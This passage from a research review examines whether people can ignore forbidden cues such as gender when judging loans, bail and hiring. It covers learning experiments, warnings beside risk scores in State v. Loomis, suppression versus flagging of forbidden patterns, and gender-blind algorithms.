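The published experiment closest to this design used coloured shapes. In *Learned predictiveness acquired through experience prevails over the influence of conflicting verbal instructions*, Cobos, Vadillo and colleagues (2018) trained 135 Spanish students to sort pairs of shapes into two categories. In each pair, one shape determined the category and the other was useless, and the students saw an error message whenever they were wrong. After 192 rounds, nearly all of them had learned which shapes to use. The researchers then told them that only certain shapes would be relevant from then on, leaving out one the students had learned to rely on and including one they had learned to ignore. The students then sorted shapes into two new categories.

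Cobos and colleagues measured attention by flashing a small white square on one of the two figures and timing how quickly the students pressed a key to show which side it was on. People respond faster on the side they are already attending to. When the square came a quarter of a second after the figures, students were faster if it landed on a figure that had been useful in training, and the instruction made no detectable difference. The researchers put the odds at nearly 9 to 1 in favour of no effect over the effect they were looking for. The students evidently understood the instruction, because it directed their attention when the figures were new to them. When the square came a second after the figures, neither training nor instruction had a clear effect.

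A loan officer has minutes to read a file, so an effect on attention that fades within a second may not matter much. The students' slower judgements are more relevant. After the second round, they rated how strongly each figure went with each new category. The instruction influenced these ratings, but training influenced them more (effect sizes of 0.05 and 0.19). Students gave a stronger rating to the figure they had learned to use and were then told to drop than to the one they had learned to ignore and were then told to use.

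An earlier experiment by Mitchell and colleagues, which Cobos and colleagues set out to check, had a more hopeful result. Mitchell's participants learned which cues predicted an outcome and then heard that the useful and useless cues would swap places. Eye tracking showed that they now looked longer at the previously useless cues, so the instruction had completely reversed their habit. Two later studies did not repeat the full reversal, and neither did Cobos and colleagues. Instructions do change what people attend to and learn, but they probably do not cancel what people have already learned.

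Cobos and colleagues measured how readily the students learned something new about an old cue, not residual reliance, which is whether they went on using it. The students could not have kept applying their old rule, because the categories changed between the two rounds. The instruction was also untrue. Every figure in the second round predicted its category equally well, so a student who ignored the instruction and kept watching a familiar figure got the right answer every time. The false instruction was a necessary part of the experiment, but it put the students in a position similar to the officer's, because they were told to disregard a cue that their feedback showed to be useful.

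The students were also much better at recalling which figures they had been told to use when the instruction agreed with their training than when it contradicted it. If the same is true of bans, the officers who most need reminding that using gender is forbidden may be those who have found it useful.

In a pilot study reported in *Protection of Prior Learning in Complex Consumer Learning Environments* (Cunha, Janiszewski and Laran, 2008), people learned that the colour of a cheese's rind predicted whether it was mild or strong, and later had the chance to learn what predicted whether a cheese was dry or creamy. In this second task, they learned less about the rind than about features they had not used before. Cunha and colleagues think that people avoid attaching a second meaning to a cue because it might disturb the first. Cobos's students instead learned more about figures that had already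 been useful, so the two studies found effects in opposite directions. In both, earlier learning shaped what came next. Cunha's participants were not asked to stop using the rind to predict strength, and nothing suggests that they did. This makes it a little doubtful that a lender could retrain a loan officer by showing a run of files in which men and women repay equally often, but nobody in these experiments had to unlearn anything.

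### Setting aside what one knew before

Psychologists at the University of Sydney asked the question more directly in *Can We Set Aside Previous Experience in a Familiar Causal Scenario?* (2020). Their 124 students played a doctor working out a patient's allergies. Each meal contained two foods, and students predicted the reaction and then saw the correct answer. Some meals paired a food that people widely associate with allergies, such as milk, with a moderately suspected one. Others paired a moderately suspected food with one that hardly anybody suspects. The researchers told half the students to use what they knew about real allergies and the other half to ignore it.

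Students who used their knowledge blamed the notorious food and put little blame on the food paired with it. Those told to ignore their knowledge blamed a food about equally whether it was paired with a notorious food or a harmless one, as a person with no prior beliefs would. But the two groups had similar memory for the meals, and both were worse at recalling which reaction had followed a middling food if it had appeared beside a notorious one. The researchers tentatively suggest that notorious foods drew the students' attention whether or not they were trying to ignore what they knew.

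The students followed the instruction less closely when they rated the notorious foods themselves. All the foods compared here, notorious or harmless, had led to a reaction in the experiment. Students who used their knowledge rated the notorious foods about 10 points more likely to be a cause than the harmless ones, and students told to ignore it rated them about 5 points more likely. If these figures are right, the instruction removed about half of the effect, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and the researchers warn that they could not assign reputations to foods at random.

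The students could easily ignore their beliefs because the feedback contained everything they needed to answer correctly. Both groups were more than 90% accurate by the end of training, so they lost no accuracy by doing so. They had also acquired those beliefs over a lifetime, outside the laboratory. The researchers ask whether cues learned within the experiment would resist instructions in the same way, and suggest a study that combines training with an instruction. If the instruction came with a legal reason, that study would be the missing test of whether people stop using learned cues that the law forbids.

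### When people know from the start

*Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* (Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to think that people can learn a banned cue even when they hear about the ban before they begin. Participants repeatedly chose between two coloured options, shown on the left and right of a screen, and earned a coin or nothing. The colour affected the chance of a coin, but the side did not, because the computer shuffled the sides at random. The researchers told everyone this, and participants had to answer every question of a quiz on the rules correctly before they could start. For half of the 504 people in the first experiment, the researchers presented the rules as a story about a wizard who buys coloured leaves, because earlier work suggested that a story helps people follow instructions.

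To see whether people used the side anyway, the researchers looked at rounds in which both colours differed from those in the round before, so the last result carried no information about the next choice. After winning a coin, people chose the same side again 47% or 48% of the time, depending on whether they had heard the story. After winning nothing, they did so 44% or 43% of the time. The story made no clear difference. People who relied more on the side also chose the better colour less often and earned less money.

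Practice did not remove the effect. Another 158 people played 600 rounds over three days, and the effect on the log-odds scale was 0.19 on the first day, 0.26 on the second and 0.39 on the third. When further experiments made the side matter instead of the colour, people learned from the colour. Those with a larger working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it, were less affected.

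These participants did not think using the side was fair, useful or a matter of principle, and it lost them money. This makes their behavior the hardest evidence so far to explain as unwillingness to ignore it. A few may have suspected a hidden pattern despite the quiz, but such suspicions should have faded over the three days, and the effect grew instead. The effect is small, three to five choices in a hundred.

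The effect might be larger for a cue that predicts the outcome. In Ben-Artzi's game, wins were equally likely on the left and the right, so the effects of feedback in each direction cancelled out over time. If women repay more often than men, feedback would favour women in almost every batch of files. An officer forbidden to use gender from the first day might therefore still come to favour women, only more slowly than a colleague free to use it. This extrapolates from shapes on a screen to people, and the early-ban group in the missing experiment would test it.

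### What obedience costs

Accuracy feedback lets people learn the cue and also gives them a reason to break the ban. Suppose participants judge 40 files and earn 10 cents for each correct answer. Someone who uses gender along with the permitted cues gets 32 files right (80%) and earns $3.20. Someone who obeys the law and ignores gender gets 28 right (70%) and earns $2.80, or 40 cents less.

Participants see this loss of accuracy one file at a time. Suppose judging with gender and judging without it give different answers on eight of the 40 files. To get four more files right, the judgement that uses gender must be right on six of the eight, and the one that ignores it on two. So when participants reject the answer that gender suggests, the feedback will mark them wrong three times out of four, and they never see any feedback that they were right to obey the rule.

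The timing of the ban also affects whether people notice what they lose. People who have practised using gender know they can score 80%, and after a late ban they see their score fall. People who heard of the ban at the start may think 70% is the best anyone can do. They lose the same 40 cents but have no way of knowing it, which is perhaps a better argument for an early ban than the hope that they will not learn the cue.

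Leaving the feedback on during the test therefore mixes two effects, because it both refreshes the learning and rewards disobedience. A researcher could separate them by continuing to show outcomes but paying a flat fee. Varying the payment for each correct answer would also help. If the remaining reliance on gender rises when a correct answer earns 50 cents, at least some people are weighing the ban against the money, which people who were unable to ignore gender would not do.

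The gap of ten percentage points in this example is large, and real cues may help much less. In the loan data of Coots and colleagues, adding gender and race improved a model's ability to rank borrowers by only 0.2 points. Ranking ability is a different measure from the share of correct answers, but if that share changed as little, a participant who obeyed the ban would lose less than a cent over 40 files. A laboratory has to use a strong cue because participants would not learn a weak one in an hour, so the missing experiment would probably exaggerate the temptation to break the ban.

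Unlike participants in the laboratory version, loan officers see outcomes only for the loans they approve. An officer who believes that women are better risks will approve borderline women and see most of them repay, but will refuse borderline men and never learn whether they would have repaid. The officer can therefore keep the belief after it has stopped being true.

Some people care about more than money. Gagnon and Nosenzo (2026) point out in *Discrimination Preferences* that some may object to judging individuals by an accurate group average because they want protected groups to be treated equally, while others may favour it because it rewards the group with higher average merit. People with the first view would give up 40 cents to obey the ban, while those with the second would break it even if they gained no money.

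People also differ in how they treat rules in general. *Small acts of defiance can snowball into widespread rule-breaking, researchers find* (2026), a news report, describes an online experiment in which Lucas Molleman of the University of Amsterdam and colleagues offered 750 Americans more money for bending the rules of a task. Roughly a third always followed the rules, whatever they saw others do. Others broke them more after seeing somebody else do it blatantly, and some went further than the person they had watched. The psychologist Stephen Reicher, who was not involved, cautioned that the task was abstract and that breaking the rules carried no penalty. The rules also did not restrict what information people could use. But if loan officers are similar, those who don't always follow the rules may break them more when they see colleagues get away with it.

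### Feedback on compliance

An experimenter could instead use feedback to support the ban. One way is to change what counts as a correct answer. In the example, the experimenter could pay 10 cents for each answer that matches the best judgement from the permitted cues alone. A participant who ignored gender and made perfect use of the permitted cues would match on all 40 files and earn $4.00. One who used gender would match on 32 and earn $3.20. Using gender would then reduce earnings by 80 cents, whereas before it increased them by 40 cents.

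Engel's $0.50 bonus worked on this principle, although it came without feedback. A lender would find it harder to set the standard. It could score its officers against a gender-blind model, but the one that Coots and colleagues built overestimated women's risk of default, and officers paid to agree with such a model would learn to overestimate it too.

Another possibility is to tell people how much weight they are giving to gender. But a single decision, such as approving one woman's loan, is not enough to tell whether gender made the difference. Even after 40 borderline files, the estimate of one officer's cue weight has a margin of error of about 1.2 either way, and a useful estimate takes closer to 1,000 files. In the laboratory, feedback on accuracy comes after every file, whereas useful feedback on compliance would come perhaps once a year.

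Officers who knew how much weight they gave a cue might also still be unable to correct it. Infobae's *Por qué el cerebro puede distorsionar las etiquetas que advierten sobre información* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, describes experiments in which a team led by Keiji Ota and Lucie Charles showed 158 people a series of red and blue squares and asked them to guess the correct colour. Each square had a label giving its reliability. A label of 50% meant that the square gave no information, but people treated such squares as though they were between 53.8% and 61.5% reliable. In two of the five experiments, the researchers also asked how much a particular square had influenced each choice. People who gave a square more weight tended to say that it had influenced them more, so they were at least partly aware of its influence but still used it.

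Unlike the officer who sincerely denies using gender, these people had some insight into their own judgement. However, nobody gave them a figure for how much weight they put on the cue or asked them to reduce it, so the experiments do not rule out that a clear report of that weight would help.

Paying people for the specific behaviour one wants has worked better. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, studied people who made bail decisions with advice from an algorithm. Paying them for correct predictions did not make them more responsive to the advice, but paying them to follow it did. This is the opposite of a ban, because people were allowed to use the advice and the researchers wanted them to. Still, the result suggests that an employer who wants staff to ignore gender should reward them for ignoring it, rather than rely on their general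 wish to do well.

Such payments may work only while they last. In *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, Dianat, Echenique and Yariv set up a market game in which firms came to discriminate against one group of workers on statistical grounds. Paying firms a subsidy to hire from that group practically ended the discrimination. When the subsidy stopped, discrimination generally returned to its original level, except after lengthy subsidies. Unlike a ban, the subsidy left firms free to refuse it. But the firms behaved as one would expect if they had changed their hiring without changing their beliefs about the workers.

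Bans on actions are much easier to obey than bans on using information. In *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026), 176 people did design tasks in which some of the available material was protected by copyright. They broke the rules in about 36% of tasks when the instructions did not mention copyright. When the instructions told them to respect it, the rate was zero for websites and pitch decks and 6.6% for merchandise. A designer can look up a picture's licence and leave the picture out, and anybody can check this afterwards. The officer has already read the name on the form and cannot leave it out in the same way.

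People probably break even this kind of rule sometimes because they don't know what it covers. In *HireWatch* (2026), human-resources staff chose interview questions from a list that included unlawful ones. They hardly ever chose questions about race or pregnancy, and most of the unlawful questions they did choose were about national origin or disability. The comparison included only 75 people.

### Giving people something else to use

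People who have learned that a cue works may look for a replacement when they lose it. The clearest case comes from American hiring, where "Ban the Box" laws in many states forbid employers to ask about criminal records until late in the hiring process. *From Information Restrictions to Employer Accountability* (Liu, 2024) describes field experiments and data analyses which found that, after these laws took effect, employers called back white applicants more often and were less likely to hire young Black men. The researchers attributed this to employers guessing at criminal records from race when they could no longer see them. The loan officer, unlike these employers, still has the forbidden information, but could make a similar substitution. The second batch of files in the missing experiment should therefore include a proxy for gender.

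Liu also ran two surveys with more than 600 people who had hiring experience, giving them a real budget to spend on a simulated hiring decision. When information about candidates' age, race and gender was restricted, they were willing to pay for it, explaining that they hoped to find the most productive worker. When they could buy information about candidates' performance instead, they stopped seeking the personal characteristics. Liu calls the evidence exploratory, but it fits the arithmetic of the 40 files. If a permitted cue raised the officer's accuracy from 70% to 79%, using gender as well might add only one more point, and obeying the ban would cost 4 cents instead of 40.

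## Warnings beside a loan application or a risk score

A lender that can't give its officers a better, permitted cue can still put a warning next to the forbidden one. People see the warning while they are deciding, whereas jurors get a judge's instruction after they have heard the evidence. In experiments, warnings that marked particular characteristics as off limits changed lending decisions. In bail decisions, warnings about the weaknesses of a whole risk score changed people's estimates of the risk but not whom they would release.

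### Suppressing a characteristic or flagging it

A program that learns from past loans finds patterns, for example that applicants with savings and a steady job usually repay. Some patterns will involve gender or age. The designer can suppress these, so that the loan officer never sees them, or flag them, which means showing them marked as off limits. Suppression is a form of blinding, although it covers only the program's output. Flagging relies on the officer to ignore the marked patterns.

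Berendt and Preibusch (2014), in *Better decision support through exploratory discrimination-aware data mining*, compared the two approaches with 215 Americans from a crowdworking site. About half played a bank clerk deciding whether to grant loans. The rest played employees of an imaginary anti-discrimination agency and predicted whether the bank would grant the loans. The instructions prohibited discrimination by gender, age, nationality or marital status.

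Participants worked through three practice cases, then six that counted. Each case listed 12 details of the applicant and the loan, three of them forbidden. Below these, bars showed four patterns from a fictional data-mining program. A bar pointed up if the pattern favoured the loan and down if it counted against it, and a longer bar meant a more certain pattern. Participants had to average the bars in each direction and follow the direction with the longer average.

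Suppose the program finds two patterns in an applicant's favour. She is a woman who wants a short loan (0.90), and she has a skilled job and a car (0.60). Two other patterns count against her. She is under 30 and rents her home (0.50), and she has other debts and wants the money for a holiday (0.70). The averages are 0.75 for and 0.60 against, so a clerk who uses all four patterns grants the loan. A clerk who drops the two patterns that involve gender or age is left with 0.60 for and 0.70 against, and refuses. This example is invented, but Berendt and Preibusch also designed their cases so that dropping the forbidden patterns always reversed the answer.

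One group saw the patterns unmarked, and another saw them with the forbidden ones in red. For the suppression group, the researchers kept the bars but replaced the forbidden characteristics with lawful ones.

| | Plain tool | Flagging | Suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns with a forbidden characteristic | 2 of 4, unmarked | 2 of 4, in red | None |
| How to reach the right answer | Notice two patterns and drop them | Drop the two red patterns | Count all four |

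Flagging and suppression both led to significantly more correct decisions than the plain tool, among both clerks and agency staff, and people did not take longer. Comparing flagging with the plain tool is the best test of a warning, because both groups had the same patterns and instructions. Apparently, people who have agreed not to discriminate still use forbidden information partly because they fail to spot it.

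Suppression is a weaker test because that group had no forbidden pattern to ignore, but it is a useful check on the other groups. Agency staff who saw the suppressed version answered correctly 77% of the time, so nearly a quarter of their answers were wrong for reasons unrelated to a forbidden pattern. Some errors in the other groups must also have come from poor arithmetic or from people's own ideas about lending.

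For each decision, participants also marked 12 possible reasons as favourable, unfavourable or irrelevant. Clerks gave the most accurate reasons with suppression and the least accurate with the plain tool. The agency's job is to notice when a bank relies on a forbidden characteristic, so for the agency Berendt and Preibusch also counted an answer as correct if it identified such a characteristic as a factor. On this measure, flagging did better than suppression. Berendt and Preibusch concluded that suppression suits people who make decisions and flagging suits people who monitor them.

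The evidence for this division of labour is weaker than the conclusion suggests. It rests on the reasons people gave, because their decisions did not differ significantly between suppression and flagging. The scoring may also have favoured suppression among clerks. By the published definition, clerks could identify eight correct reasons per case with suppression but only four with flagging, because reasons taken from a pattern they had to drop did not count. Flagging's advantage among monitors had a p-value of 0.02, above the researchers' threshold of 0.01.

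Still, analysts cannot monitor information that a designer has removed from their tool. Berendt and Preibusch give the example of employers who discriminate against mothers. An analyst who looks only at all women or all parents may miss this, and a tool that suppresses gender would make it harder to find.

Some participants went on using forbidden characteristics. In each case, one to five of the 37 clerks in the suppression group (3% to 14%) gave a forbidden characteristic as a reason although the program had not used one. Some participants seem to have inferred from an applicant's children that the applicant was married. Another wrote that they had reduced a number "a little bit because it included her being a female as a reason". This person evidently wanted to obey and thought a small reduction was enough.

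Others seemed to think that only unfavourable treatment is discrimination. Participants marked forbidden characteristics as irrelevant 80% of the time when the program counted them against the applicant, and 75% of the time when it counted them in the applicant's favour. A loan officer who favours women could easily make the same mistake, since favouring them may feel like generosity rather than discrimination against men.

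Participants in the experiment had no financial incentive to break the ban, because only lawful answers counted as correct and good performance could earn them a bonus of up to $1.50. Loan officers who believe that gender predicts repayment could recognise a red bar just as easily, but they have more reason to let it influence their decisions.

### Warning the people who build the model

A lender can also warn people earlier, when they choose the data for a model. Li and Toxtli-Hernández (2026), in *Eliciting Fairness via Micro-Ethics Embedded Interfaces for Machine Learning Workflows*, gave non-experts ten minutes to build the most accurate model they could for predicting mortgage approvals. Participants ticked the information they wanted the model to use from a list that included race, gender and ethnicity. For half of them, ticking any of these three brought up a warning that the selected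 fields could introduce bias, but they could ignore it. After training a model, this half also saw a chart of how often the model approved suitable applicants from each demographic group. The other half saw only measures of accuracy.

People who saw the warning and chart used an average of 1.12 of the three characteristics, compared with 2.35 for people who did not. The models made by people who saw them also treated groups more equally. Among applicants who deserved approval according to the data, the largest gap between groups in the model's approval rate was about 5 percentage points with the warning and chart and 14 without.

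The study had 34 participants, 17 in each group, after the researchers excluded 14 of the 48 they had recruited. The effect on the choice of characteristics was still significant (p = 0.002), but the published statistics imply that the true difference could be anywhere from about half a characteristic to two. A study this small will usually miss any effect much smaller than a standard deviation, so its null results are weak evidence that there was no effect. Li and Toxtli-Hernández found no significant difference in how usable people thought the tool was, and concluded that such warnings need not make a tool harder to use. Their figures are compatible with the warning and chart making the tool's rating anywhere from 3 points better to nearly 12 points worse on a 100-point scale.

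Another problem is that everyone who saw the warning also saw the chart, and more participants would not fix this. People could train several models within the ten minutes, and the chart would have shown them how much the groups differed each time. The researchers mention that several participants credited the warning, but measuring its effect would require a third group that saw only the warning.

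The caution was also milder than a ban. It said that the characteristics could cause bias, but not that using them in a credit model might be illegal. People who saw it still used about one of the three characteristics on average. A lender that wanted none of them in its model would do better to remove them from the list.

### What the Wisconsin court allowed

Judges in several American states receive a computer-generated estimate of the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court (2016) decided how judges may use COMPAS, a tool that produces these estimates, in sentencing. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, kept its method secret.

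In *State v. Eric L. Loomis* (Justice Bradley, 2016), prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him a high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, but later said that the sentence would have been the same without the score. In effect, the judge claimed that the score had a cue weight of zero, which nobody can check from a single sentencing decision.

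Loomis argued that he could not challenge a secret method, that the score described a group and not him as an individual, and that it took his gender into account. The court rejected all three arguments. On gender, it accepted the accuracy argument described earlier and also held that Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on gender. Such reliance is hard to prove when a judge gives several reasons for a sentence.

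The court did limit what judges may do with a score. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They may use it as one factor, but not the deciding one, in judging whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. They may also consider it when choosing an alternative to prison for low-risk offenders or setting the conditions of probation. The permitted and forbidden uses are hard to separate, because a judge who concludes, partly from a score, that an offender cannot be supervised safely is already close to deciding on prison.

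The court also required written warnings in every report that contains a score. A Harvard Law Review comment, *State v. Loomis* (2017), counts five:

- the company's secrecy prevents anyone from seeing how it calculates the scores;
- scores rest on group data and cannot identify a particular high-risk individual;
- the tool compares offenders with a national sample, and nobody had yet checked its accuracy in Wisconsin;
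- studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- the tool was designed for decisions that the state's corrections department makes after sentencing.

The comment predicted that the warnings would not work. Judges cannot tell from them how serious the criticisms are, or how far to discount a score, and rarely know enough about statistics to work it out. They are also under pressure to use the tools, which some states require. A number can also act as an anchor, pulling a person's judgement towards it even if they distrust it. The comment recommended excluding tools with secret methods or restricting their use until researchers had studied them further.

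### Testing the warnings

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested this prediction with 878 American laypeople who had jury experience. Participants judged 50 real defendants, and the researchers knew which of them had committed another crime within two years. According to the abstract on Max Planck Law's page for the study, the court's warnings changed participants' risk estimates and confidence, but not their bail decisions. Participants did not get better at identifying the defendants who reoffended.

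Engel and Grgić-Hlača then tried to make the warnings stronger. Rewriting them in plain language made essentially no difference, and neither did adding that the program was not very accurate. This is evidence against the idea that the warnings failed only because they were vague, although overall accuracy doesn't measure how biased a score is against minority defendants. Using more cases of violent crime did not change the results either.

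Only the combination of outcome feedback, payment for correct answers and strong graphical warnings clearly affected decisions. Participants who received all three followed the program less, but they rejected its advice more often when the advice was closer to the truth. A warning that a program makes mistakes does not identify which advice is wrong, so people who take it seriously may discard good advice along with bad.

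In the earlier experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, mentioned in the previous section, the advice itself had little effect. In the main study, 103 people read short descriptions of defendants, predicted whether each would reoffend within two years, saw the program's prediction and then answered again. They knew the program was right 68% of the time, but they changed their answer in only 7.6% of cases, usually to agree with it. Their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%. They were more likely to switch when the program predicted that a defendant would not reoffend.

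The researchers expected people to rely on the program more if they could see how it performed. In a second study, they revealed after each case whether the defendant had reoffended, but participants followed the program's advice no more than before. It made no difference whether the program was mostly right or mostly wrong in the early cases.

Part of the explanation may be that the feedback was hard to learn from. Before seeing the advice, people in the main study disagreed with the program in about 14 of the 50 cases. The reported accuracies imply that the program was right in roughly nine of these and the person in five, a difference that someone who isn't keeping score could easily miss. The pattern was easier to notice in the previous section's loan officer example, where going by gender gave the right answer on six of eight disputed files. Each version of the feedback study also had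 only 20 people, so a modest effect could have gone undetected.

### Why an estimate can change and the decision stay the same

A bail decision has only two options, so most changes in a risk estimate do not affect it. Suppose someone releases every defendant whose risk seems to be below 50%. A warning that lowers an estimate from 52% to 48% changes the decision, but one that lowers it from 80% to 70% does not. If the estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 100% and the warning lowers them all by five points, one decision in 20 changes.

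Even this probably exaggerates the effect, because a warning about reliability gives people a reason to return to their own opinion, not to assume that scores are too high. In the 2019 experiment, that opinion already matched the program's in 72% of cases. Participants switched to the program's answer in 340 of 5,150 cases, or about three each, so a warning that made everyone ignore the program could have reversed only those three decisions. The criminal record in the Jason Wells case also had little influence for a warning to remove.

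People may have been less willing to change their answers because they had already committed to them before seeing the advice. Engel and Grgić-Hlača tested this by leaving out the first round for some participants, and the warnings still had no effect on bail decisions.

It can also be sensible to become less confident and still make the same decision. Someone who hears that a weather forecast is unreliable may lower their estimate of the chance of rain from 80% to 60% and still take an umbrella. A person who learns that nobody has tested COMPAS in Wisconsin has reason to be less confident but no reason to think that this defendant is safer. The warning about minority offenders is the exception, because it suggests that some scores are too high. But people need to know the defendant's race to act on it, and the descriptions in the 2019 experiment gave only sex and age, not race.

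Participants may instead have adjusted their estimates because the warning made it obvious that the researchers expected them to. Lowering a number is easy, while releasing a defendant, even an imaginary one, feels like taking responsibility. A researcher could test this by paying people for accurate estimates, so that changing a number just to please the researcher could lose them money. The study could also include more defendants near each participant's own cut-off for release, where a real change of mind should change some decisions.

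The red bars in the lending experiment worked under much better conditions than the court's warnings. They identified exactly which information to leave out, and leaving it out always reversed the correct answer. The court's warnings gave general reasons for doubt and left people to decide what to do about them. This fits the earlier evidence that a warning works better if it names the cue, but the two experiments differ in so many ways that the comparison is only suggestive. A proper test would give both types of warning to people judging the same files.

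### From laypeople to judges

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues chose laypeople because judges differ in whether they already work with risk scores and in their courts' attitudes to detention, and these differences could hide the effect of the advice. Their participants were more often white, liberal and university-educated than the general public. The researchers had selected people who had reported jury service, but only about three-quarters confirmed it when asked again in the survey.

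The participants had a few lines of text about each defendant and no responsibility for what happened next, whereas a judge has a full report, hears from both sides and may face criticism if a released defendant commits a crime. The extra information might make a judge rely less on a score, but a busy judge might rely on it more, particularly if following it offers some protection from blame. We can't tell from the experiments which effect is stronger.

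Laypeople may also be a poor guide because they disagreed with the program so often, in 23% of cases even after seeing its advice. Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to override COMPAS in about 10% of cases, according to guidance that the Wisconsin Supreme Court quoted. This is only an expected rate, but if judges follow scores that closely, the scores would have more influence for a warning to remove than the advice had in the laboratory.

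Judges may respond more to being told what to do than to being told how likely something is. The Minneapolis Fed's article *Who decides* reports that Kentucky judges made different bail decisions once they received recommendations as well as risk predictions, although the predictions had not changed. The court's warnings only describe the tool's weaknesses and don't tell judges what to decide.

The court's limits on how judges may use a score are closer to an instruction, but the experiments did not test them. Participants decided on bail or predicted reoffending, whereas the Loomis ruling concerns sentencing, where a judge may consider the score for one purpose but must disregard it for another. Judges must also explain which factors other than the score support the sentence. Having to give reasons may make them more careful, as it perhaps does for jurors who deliberate. Or it may just teach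 them to mention the seriousness of the crime and the defendant's record, which were already among the trial judge's reasons in Loomis.

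## Hiding gender from the algorithm but not from the person

Engineers can make an algorithm ignore gender by leaving that information out of its data. This is a common way to comply with discrimination law, and computer scientists call it fairness through unawareness. But the person using the algorithm can still take gender into account. A loan officer, for example, can infer it from an applicant's first name and adjust the risk score.

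Something similar seems to happen in American criminal justice, where risk tools leave out race but the people who use the scores know the defendant's race. *On Human Factors in Machine Fairness* (Wömmel, 2025), a doctoral dissertation in behavioural economics, cites two field studies. Davenport (2023) found that police officers issued more warrants for Black defendants than for white defendants with identical scores. Albright (2019) found that judges departed from the tool's assessment towards stricter bond conditions more for Black defendants than for similar white ones. Officers and judges may have known things that the researchers did not, so these studies cannot prove that race caused the disparities.

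### How a person adds gender back

Gillis and colleagues' study, which asked people to estimate strangers' maths scores, also contains a formal model of someone who decides with the help of a prediction. The person starts with a belief about how people with a given file turn out, which may be wrong and may differ for men and women. The person then sees a prediction, revises the belief and decides.

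A prediction that takes gender into account gives the person evidence about men and women separately, so it can correct a mistaken belief about the difference between them. A gender-blind prediction gives evidence only about men and women together. The person may learn that they were too pessimistic overall, but they learn nothing about the difference, so they keep their original belief about it.

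In an invented example, a loan officer thinks that 25% of women and 35% of men with a certain kind of file will default. The true figures are 19% and 21%, and half of the applicants with such files are women. The lender refuses anyone whose risk seems above 22%, so the officer, working alone, refuses them all. A gender-blind tool then gives every such file a risk of 20%. The officer trusts the tool completely but knows that it leaves out gender, so he or she reads 20% as the average of a lower figure for women and a higher one for men.

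| | Woman's risk | Man's risk | Gap | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer alone | 25% | 35% | 10 points | Refuses both |
| Officer with a blind score of 20% | 15% | 25% | 10 points | Approves only the woman |
| Officer with scores that use gender | 19% | 21% | 2 points | Approves both |

The blind score makes both of the officer's estimates more accurate. But the officer, who used to refuse everyone, now treats a man and a woman with the same file differently, which is direct discrimination even though the tool complies with the law.

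A better blind tool would not help. If *s* is the blind score and δ is the number of points by which the officer thinks men's risk exceeds women's, the officer's estimates are

$$r_{\text{woman}} = s - \frac{\delta}{2}, \qquad r_{\text{man}} = s + \frac{\delta}{2}.$$

The difference between them is δ at every score. Gillis and colleagues conclude from their model that leaving the protected characteristic out of a prediction may not reduce the disparity in the final decisions, and may even increase it.

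This depends on the officer thinking carefully about what the score means. A less careful officer might average the score and their own estimate. With the blind score, that officer would estimate 22.5% for the woman and 27.5% for the man, a gap of 5 points. With scores that use gender, the gap would be 6 points, so the blind tool is slightly better for this officer.

Using gender in the prediction also helps only if the officer exaggerates the real difference. An officer who saw no difference between men and women would learn of a two-point gap from the tool and might start to act on it. An officer who didn't know that the scores already included gender could count it twice, turning 19% and 21% into 14% and 26%. Officers could also double-count gender with a blind tool that captures some of its effect through proxies.

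### The experiment with maths scores

Gillis and colleagues tested the idea on 1,241 people. Predictions that used gender reduced the average gender disparity in participants' estimates. Participants had tended to underrate women, so information about each gender moved their estimates in the right direction.

The support for the model is weaker than this suggests. Gillis and colleagues call their results preliminary, and the results differ between the weighted and balanced versions of their sample. Wömmel points out that the predictions were simple group averages, not the output of a trained algorithm, and that nobody asked participants beforehand what they believed about gender and maths. The model is about those beliefs, so the experiment can't show that the disparity shrank because the predictions corrected them. Unlike the officer in the example, who made a simpler mistake, the participants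 seemed mainly to misunderstand age and education, and averages that separate men from women could correct that too.

### A blind algorithm in a hiring experiment

Wömmel's own experiment used a real algorithm. In a preliminary study, 400 Americans took two maths and science tests. One score served as their performance in a fictional job, and the other was the main input to an algorithm that predicted who would finish in the top half. Men and women did equally well. Wömmel then chose eight of the 400 as job candidates and showed their CVs to 1,251 other Americans. The CVs gave each candidate's gender and education, and whether they were born in an odd or even month.

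Participants estimated each candidate's chance of being in the top half, saw the algorithm's prediction, revised their estimates and decided whom to hire. They doubled a $2.50 stake if they hired a top performer and lost it if they hired anyone else. Wömmel told some participants that the algorithm used the other test score and everything on the CV, others that it left out gender, and others that it left out month of birth. All participants saw the same predictions, which were correct for all eight candidates, so the groups differed only in what they had been told about the algorithm.

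Wömmel had registered the experiment in the American Economic Association's trial registry, under number 14169, as *Algorithmic Fairness* (2024). The entry still lists the trial as in development and links to no paper, but the dissertation reports the results.

Participants trusted the gender-blind algorithm less. They put its accuracy at 62.4% on average, against 65.6% for the full version and 64.7% for the one without month of birth. They also revised their estimates somewhat less after seeing its predictions, although this difference may be due to chance (p = 0.071). The odds of hiring a man and rejecting a woman with an otherwise identical CV were 63% higher with the gender-blind algorithm than with the full one (p = 0.021). Leaving out month of birth had no such effect.

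The 63% depends heavily on what Wömmel counted. The analysis covers the 728 participants who had not rated women above men at the start, and it drops every pair of candidates from which a participant hired only the woman. If people who distrust an algorithm simply choose more erratically, they would hire only the man more often and only the woman more often, but this measure would capture only the first increase. Overall hiring rates among the same participants changed little. With the gender-blind algorithm they hired 51.1% of the men and 48.6% of the women, compared with 50.0% and 50.4% with the full version, and the change in the gap was not statistically significant.

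The results only partly fit the Gillis model. Participants who expected men to do better favoured men more in hiring, perhaps especially with the gender-blind algorithm (p = 0.089). But the model does not explain why people who thought gender irrelevant also doubted the blind version. They seem to have reacted to hearing that the algorithm lacked some information. A lender that, for transparency, tells its officers their tool ignores gender could therefore make them rely on it less.

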